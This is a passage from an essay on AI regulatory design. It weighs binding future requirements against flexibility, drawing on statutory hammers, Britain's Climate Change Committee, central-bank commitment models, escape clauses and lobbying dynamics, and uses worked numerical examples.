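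The 2025 decision matters for the draft step because private testing firms measure the trigger. The Court contrasted two old coal cases. It had rejected a law that let some coal producers set rules for the rest of the industry, but accepted one under which private parties made recommendations that an agency could approve, change or refuse. So the testing firms could run the trial, but the regulator should review and adopt their result before the requirement starts.

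### Default rules for a late agency

An agency can also break a promise by doing nothing, for example by never writing the standard that a requirement depends on. Congress tried to prevent this in the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*. The law gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deadlines of 24 to 66 months to review hazardous wastes and decide which ones companies could safely put in or on the ground. If the EPA had not cleared a waste by the deadline, the law in most cases banned it from land disposal.

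Lawyers call such a default a hammer, because it falls if the agency is late. The 1984 law had another for businesses that produce small amounts of hazardous waste. Unless the EPA issued rules for them by 31 March 1986, they would have to follow requirements Congress had written. The EPA published its rules on 24 March. The hammer probably helped, since agencies so often miss ordinary deadlines, but the timing doesn't prove it.

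A hammer also changes what companies want. Companies usually gain from delaying a new rule, but under the land ban, delay would have left them with nowhere to put their waste, so they had a reason to help the EPA finish its rules. Bradley Karkkainen, a law professor, calls the ban a "penalty default", meaning a default so unwelcome that people will work to replace it. *Statutory Hammers* (2026) argues that a hammer also changes what companies get from winning a lawsuit. When a court strikes down an ordinary rule, companies usually go back to having no rule at all. With a hammer in the statute, they get Congress's default, which they may like even less than the rule they challenged.

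Congress has seldom used hammers, and some lawyers prefer other remedies. Sylvester (2024) would rather have courts enforce ordinary deadlines strictly. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, proposes rewarding agencies for meeting deadlines. Either might produce rules sooner, but a hammer would do more to help developers plan, because they can read the default years ahead. If a court orders a late agency to decide, developers still don't know what the agency will decide.

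A backstop date in an AI statute works as a hammer if the statute also contains a default requirement that companies can follow without the regulator's help. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules didn't meet this condition, because they depended on standards that were late. Lawmakers must also be willing to let the default take effect. If it barred companies from releasing new models until the regulator acted, the legislature would almost certainly step in. A default that required secure storage to an existing military or banking standard would be clumsy, but lawmakers could accept it.

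### Monitors and stubborn officials

Britain uses an independent monitor for climate policy. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government sets limits on emissions for five-year periods, about twelve years ahead. The Climate Change Committee, a group of outside experts, advises on each limit and reports to Parliament on progress every year, and ministers must reply. The committee can't give orders, but its reports make a broken promise easier to see and so more damaging to the government. The limits themselves are law, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting them were unlawful.

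A similar committee for AI could publish the yearly forecast in the draft step and announce whether the trigger has been met. Officials who don't want to enforce a requirement would then no longer decide whether it was due.

Another device is to appoint someone who wants to enforce the rules more than the government does. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that society can gain from a central banker who gives inflation "too large" a weight compared with employment. People expect such a banker to keep inflation low, so the banker needs no promise. When the economy suffers a large shock, however, the banker does too little to protect jobs. Rogoff concluded that the ideal weight is large but finite.

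In the earlier worked example, an official who counts the harm of 10 as 16 would withdraw an unprepared developer's product even without having promised to, because the loss from withdrawing it is only 15. If developers knew this, they would prepare. If hospitals had come to depend on the product, so that withdrawing it meant a loss of 30, this official would still waive the requirement, but one who gave the harm infinite weight would not. Even the first official will sometimes be too strict, since society loses 15 when the product is withdrawn and would lose only 10 from a waiver.

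The government also has to leave the official in place. A minister who can dismiss a strict regulator cheaply has not delegated very much.

### What can't bind

No legislature can stop its successors from repealing a law. In October 2025 Britain's Conservative Party promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, which Parliament had passed almost unanimously in 2008. Legislators could likewise rewrite the automatic changes in Skladany's adaptive laws before they took effect.

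Repeal is harder in some countries than in others. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on governing AI, points out that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. If Congress enacted a path, it would probably stay in force for years, even if everyone agreed that its second step was badly written.

A US agency acting on its own has less power to promise. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that agencies generally have to publish a proposal and collect public comments before they make a rule. A court can throw out the rule if officials had closed their minds beforehand. By law, then, most agency statements about future rules are Delphic. An agency head who says in 2027 that audits will be compulsory in 2029 can only be making a forecast, however firm the wording.

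The agency can partly avoid this problem by consulting on all the steps at once and issuing them as a single rule whose steps take effect at later dates. To remove a step, it would have to consult again and give reasons that satisfy a court. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to scrap a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts because the agency had not explained it adequately. A new administration can still change the rule, but it needs time and evidence.

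Governments can also bind themselves by contract. In the 1980s US regulators promised favourable accounting treatment to savings banks that took over failing ones. Congress ended that treatment in 1989, and in 1996 the Supreme Court held the government liable for breach of contract. An AI regulator with the right powers could promise a developer that until 2031 it won't require more than four weeks of testing. Contracts work well for promises to be lenient, because the developer will sue if the regulator breaks them, but badly for promises to be strict, because no developer will sue to have its own product withdrawn.

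### The case for keeping options open

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should hold off on most AI rules but spend heavily on the capacity to make them. Their starting point is that AI could change society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that it is deeply uncertain what such systems will do. Governments have a poor record of predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to regulate home taping, and the personal computer made the law mostly obsolete almost immediately.

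They also think rules are hard to remove. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That number leaves out earlier experiments and failed runs, so it understates the full cost, but a threshold based on training cost would still have missed the model. If SB 1047 had become law, California would have needed another law to change the $100 million threshold.

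For now, Winter and Bullock mostly want governments to have more information and staff. Developers would report safety tests and security measures to the government, and employees who reported dangers would have legal protection. Governments would test models themselves, pay experts more and keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. Winter and Bullock think this would burden companies very little. By their account, a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed and its successor abandoned would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

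This still allows for a conditional path, because Winter and Bullock list if-then commitments among the flexible rules that regulators could use. They disagree with supporters of binding promises about who can change the details. They would let an agency update definitions and thresholds under the supervision of elected politicians, while a statute like the one in *Field v. Clark* would fix the trigger in advance. Warsh similarly complains that guidance holds a central bank to a predetermined course, although he has much better data about the economy than any regulator has about future AI.

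Economists have a formal argument for learning about a technology before adopting it widely. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that raises growth but may turn out to be harmful, in which case some industries that adopted it can't stop using it. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later.

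In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a future disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After ten years without one, the chance that a disaster is still to come has fallen to about 13%. Half of the industries using the technology could not abandon it after a disaster. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, but almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points, because a more powerful technology also does more damage when it goes wrong.

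Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that these times depend on guesses about several numbers. They argue for delaying the technology, whereas Winter and Bullock would delay the rules, so a regulator can't cite both for the same policy. One of Acemoglu and Lensman's proposals is a path that starts strict and loosens. The government bars the technology from the industries where it could do the most damage, and lifts the ban once the technology has proved safe enough. Companies should find such a path fairly easy to believe, since the government will want to lift the ban anyway if nothing has gone wrong.

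Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed no matter how widely they use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that society discovers harms by using AI, and finds that faster adoption is then generally better. The right assumption depends on the harm. Hospitals will learn a diagnostic tool's error rate mainly by using it. Learning about biological weapons through use would be too dangerous, but a laboratory trial with a harmless organism can provide some of the same information.

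Until a government commits to future rules, developers don't know which safeguards to build. Gans cites a study in which patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after courts seemed likely to extend makers' liability, though the companies may have feared the liability itself more than the uncertainty. *From Principles to Rules*, which recommends starting with broad principles, assumes that leading developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and says that more specific rules might be better if they can't. Large developers can probably survive the uncertainty, but they may not spend money on a secure data centre that no rule yet requires.

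Winter and Bullock themselves argue that governments can't wait for unmistakable danger before they hire experts, set up secure testing, and start on the slowest safeguards, because these take years. They propose that the government publish voluntary security standards and make them a condition of federal grants and contracts. This would give developers a target, and give those that want government work a reason to meet it.

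### When compliance turns out to be impossible

In the earlier worked example, spending 4 on safety engineering prevented harm worth 10, and withdrawing an unprepared developer's product cost society 15. Suppose now that there is a probability π that the engineering doesn't work and nobody can find another way to comply. Even a developer that invested then has an unsafe product. The regulator can make no promise, make an unconditional promise to withdraw unsafe products, or make a promise with an escape clause that allows a waiver if no means of compliance exists. Society's losses are:

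| The regulator's choice | If compliance is possible | If it is impossible | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No promise | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unconditional promise | 4 | 4 + 15 = 19 | 4 + 15π |
| Promise with an escape clause | 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 10π |

Compared with making no promise, the unconditional promise is worth 6 − 15π and the one with an escape clause is worth 6 − 10π. If π is 0.2, these values are 3 and 4. The unconditional promise is worse than no promise once π exceeds 0.4, and the one with an escape clause is worse once π exceeds 0.6.

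These figures assume that the developer believes the promise and invests. If it doesn't invest, it loses 12 whenever compliance was possible. If compliance was impossible, investing just adds 4 to its loss. It therefore invests if 12(1 − π) is greater than 4, which means π must be below two thirds. The escape clause doesn't change this condition.

The escape clause also makes the promise easier to believe. Under the unconditional promise, the regulator will sometimes have to withdraw a product even though its developer did everything it could, and even though withdrawal costs 15 and prevents harm of only 10. Developers will doubt that the regulator would do this. With the clause, a regulator facing well-prepared developers never has to.

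But if leaving the product on sale does more harm than the 15 lost by withdrawing it, withdrawal is better even if no safeguard exists, and an escape clause would only hinder it. The draft of step 2, which concerns help with biological weapons, therefore has no escape clause. Escape clauses belong in requirements against moderate harm, such as rules on testing for bias.

### How escape clauses go wrong

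An escape clause is useful only if the regulator uses it for the right reason. The economist Susanne Lohmann studied this problem in 1992 by changing Rogoff's model. Her government appoints a strict central banker but incurs a penalty if it dismisses the banker. In ordinary times the penalty outweighs the benefit of dismissal, so the banker acts independently and people expect low inflation. After an extreme shock the benefit would outweigh the penalty, so the banker gives way just far enough to keep the job. Society gets most of the credibility of a strict banker and some flexibility when it is most useful.

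Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, is less hopeful. In his model, a government promises a fixed exchange rate but may change it in a crisis if it accepts a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, which would raise prices, they ask for higher wages. Higher wages reduce employment, so the government wants to devalue after a smaller shock than before, and the workers' expectation proves correct. The same escape clause with the same penalty can therefore lead either to rare, justified devaluations or to an outcome far worse than a permanently fixed rate.

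AI developers could make an escape clause fail in a similar way. If they all expect a waiver, none of them builds the safeguard. When the requirement takes effect, nobody can comply, and the regulator concludes that compliance is impossible.

Lohmann's solution needs a change to work here. In her model, a fixed penalty for stepping in separates extreme shocks from ordinary ones because the government gains more by stepping in after an extreme one. In the worked example, the regulator saves 5 by granting a waiver both when the safeguard doesn't exist and when the developer never tried to build it. Any penalty low enough to permit the first waiver also permits the second. Raising the penalty has a drawback too, since Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) observe in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule* that policymakers hold back from strong commitments because they fear the consequences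 of breaking them.

The penalty for granting a waiver should therefore depend on evidence. If an independent body certifies that no developer could have complied, the regulator could grant the waiver freely. Without a certificate, it would need a vote in the legislature. Obstfeld points out that such a penalty has to fall on the officials and not on the public, and gives a cut in their salaries as an example.

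The US Clean Air Act of 1970 had an escape clause that depended on evidence. Carmakers could get one extra year to meet emissions standards if they had made a good-faith effort, the technology was not available and the delay was essential to the public interest. The National Academy of Sciences studied whether the technology was feasible. The EPA refused the extra year in 1972. In February 1973 a court told the EPA to reconsider, partly because of the economic damage that would result if the agency had been too optimistic. The EPA granted the extra year that April, but carmakers still introduced catalytic converters in 1975.

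The checking doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose π is 0.2, and an unprepared developer has a probability s of persuading the regulator that a safeguard was impossible when it wasn't. The developer expects to lose 12 × 0.8 × (1 − s) by not investing, which is more than 4 as long as s is below about 58%. The easiest check is whether anyone has complied. If one developer meets the requirement, compliance is possible, and the clause should then close for everyone else, perhaps after a short period for catching up. Developers could still agree that none will be first, but each would be giving up the chance to take its rivals' customers.

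### Lobbying and incumbents

A long path gives companies more time to fight it. Suppose developers think lobbying has a 10% chance each year of blocking a requirement. A requirement that starts in four years then has a 66% chance of taking effect, which is enough to make the developer in the example prepare. If the yearly chance is 25%, that falls to 32%, just under the one third the developer needs. A requirement that starts in two years would still have a 56% chance.

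Early notice also has political advantages. Companies may object less to a cost that is four years away, and they don't yet know which of them will be behind when the requirement starts. Once the path is law, it creates supporters. Testing firms hire staff to do the work, and a developer that has paid for secure storage wants its rivals to pay for it too. But a regulator shouldn't rely on this support, since the EU firms that prepared early don't seem to have spoken up for the original dates.

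Opponents of a path also object that today's largest companies would help write it. Those companies have the models, the data and the technical staff, so officials will ask them what is feasible. If the path's details describe how those companies already work, a newcomer with a different method will have to copy them. Fixed compliance costs also favor large companies. A cost of $10 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, and 20% for one that earns $50 million.

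A regulator can reduce the second problem by exempting companies that spend little on AI, as in the draft step, but the rule would then miss some dangerous models. It can reduce the first by specifying results instead of methods. A requirement to keep out a well-funded criminal group lets a newcomer choose how to do it, while a list of approved hardware doesn't. But vague rules aren't necessarily fairer, because the companies that can afford to meet officials every month have the best chance of settling the details.

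### What each side would need to show

Supporters of binding promises need to name a safeguard that is likely to be the right one when the requirement takes effect. The break-even values of π, 0.4 without an escape clause and 0.6 with one, are high enough to leave room for a lot of doubt. Secure storage for model weights probably meets this standard, since armed forces and banks have protected valuable secrets for decades. The case for the research approvals in step 3 of the invented table looks much weaker, because nobody has yet shown how an official could decide on them quickly enough to be useful.

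Regulators also need evidence that developers would not build the safeguard anyway, and a commitment device that lawmakers will not change. If lawmakers make a promise and then withdraw it, a developer that believed it is worse off than if they had promised nothing.

Supporters of flexibility need to show that a government that waits will be able to act in time, since flexibility is of little use otherwise. Winter and Bullock would find this hard to show for the United States, because they write that the federal government has "thus far proven totally incapable" of passing AI legislation. They could reply that Congress should give an agency the power now and let it choose when to use it, but that would also require Congress to pass a law.

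Evidence that developers can add safeguards late would also strengthen the case against binding the regulator tightly, because the regulator would then enforce the requirement without having promised anything. Suppose late engineering costs 7, including the sales lost while the product is suspended. The developer compares a cost of 4 now with an expected cost of 7(1 − π) later. It prepares early if π is below 3/7, or about 0.43, which is also when early preparation is best for society. The regulator then only has to make roughly clear what it would require.

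Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how long each safeguard takes to build, which regulators could investigate now. They could ask developers, but developers have a reason to exaggerate. Construction firms, suppliers of security equipment and government agencies that have built similar facilities could give more neutral estimates.
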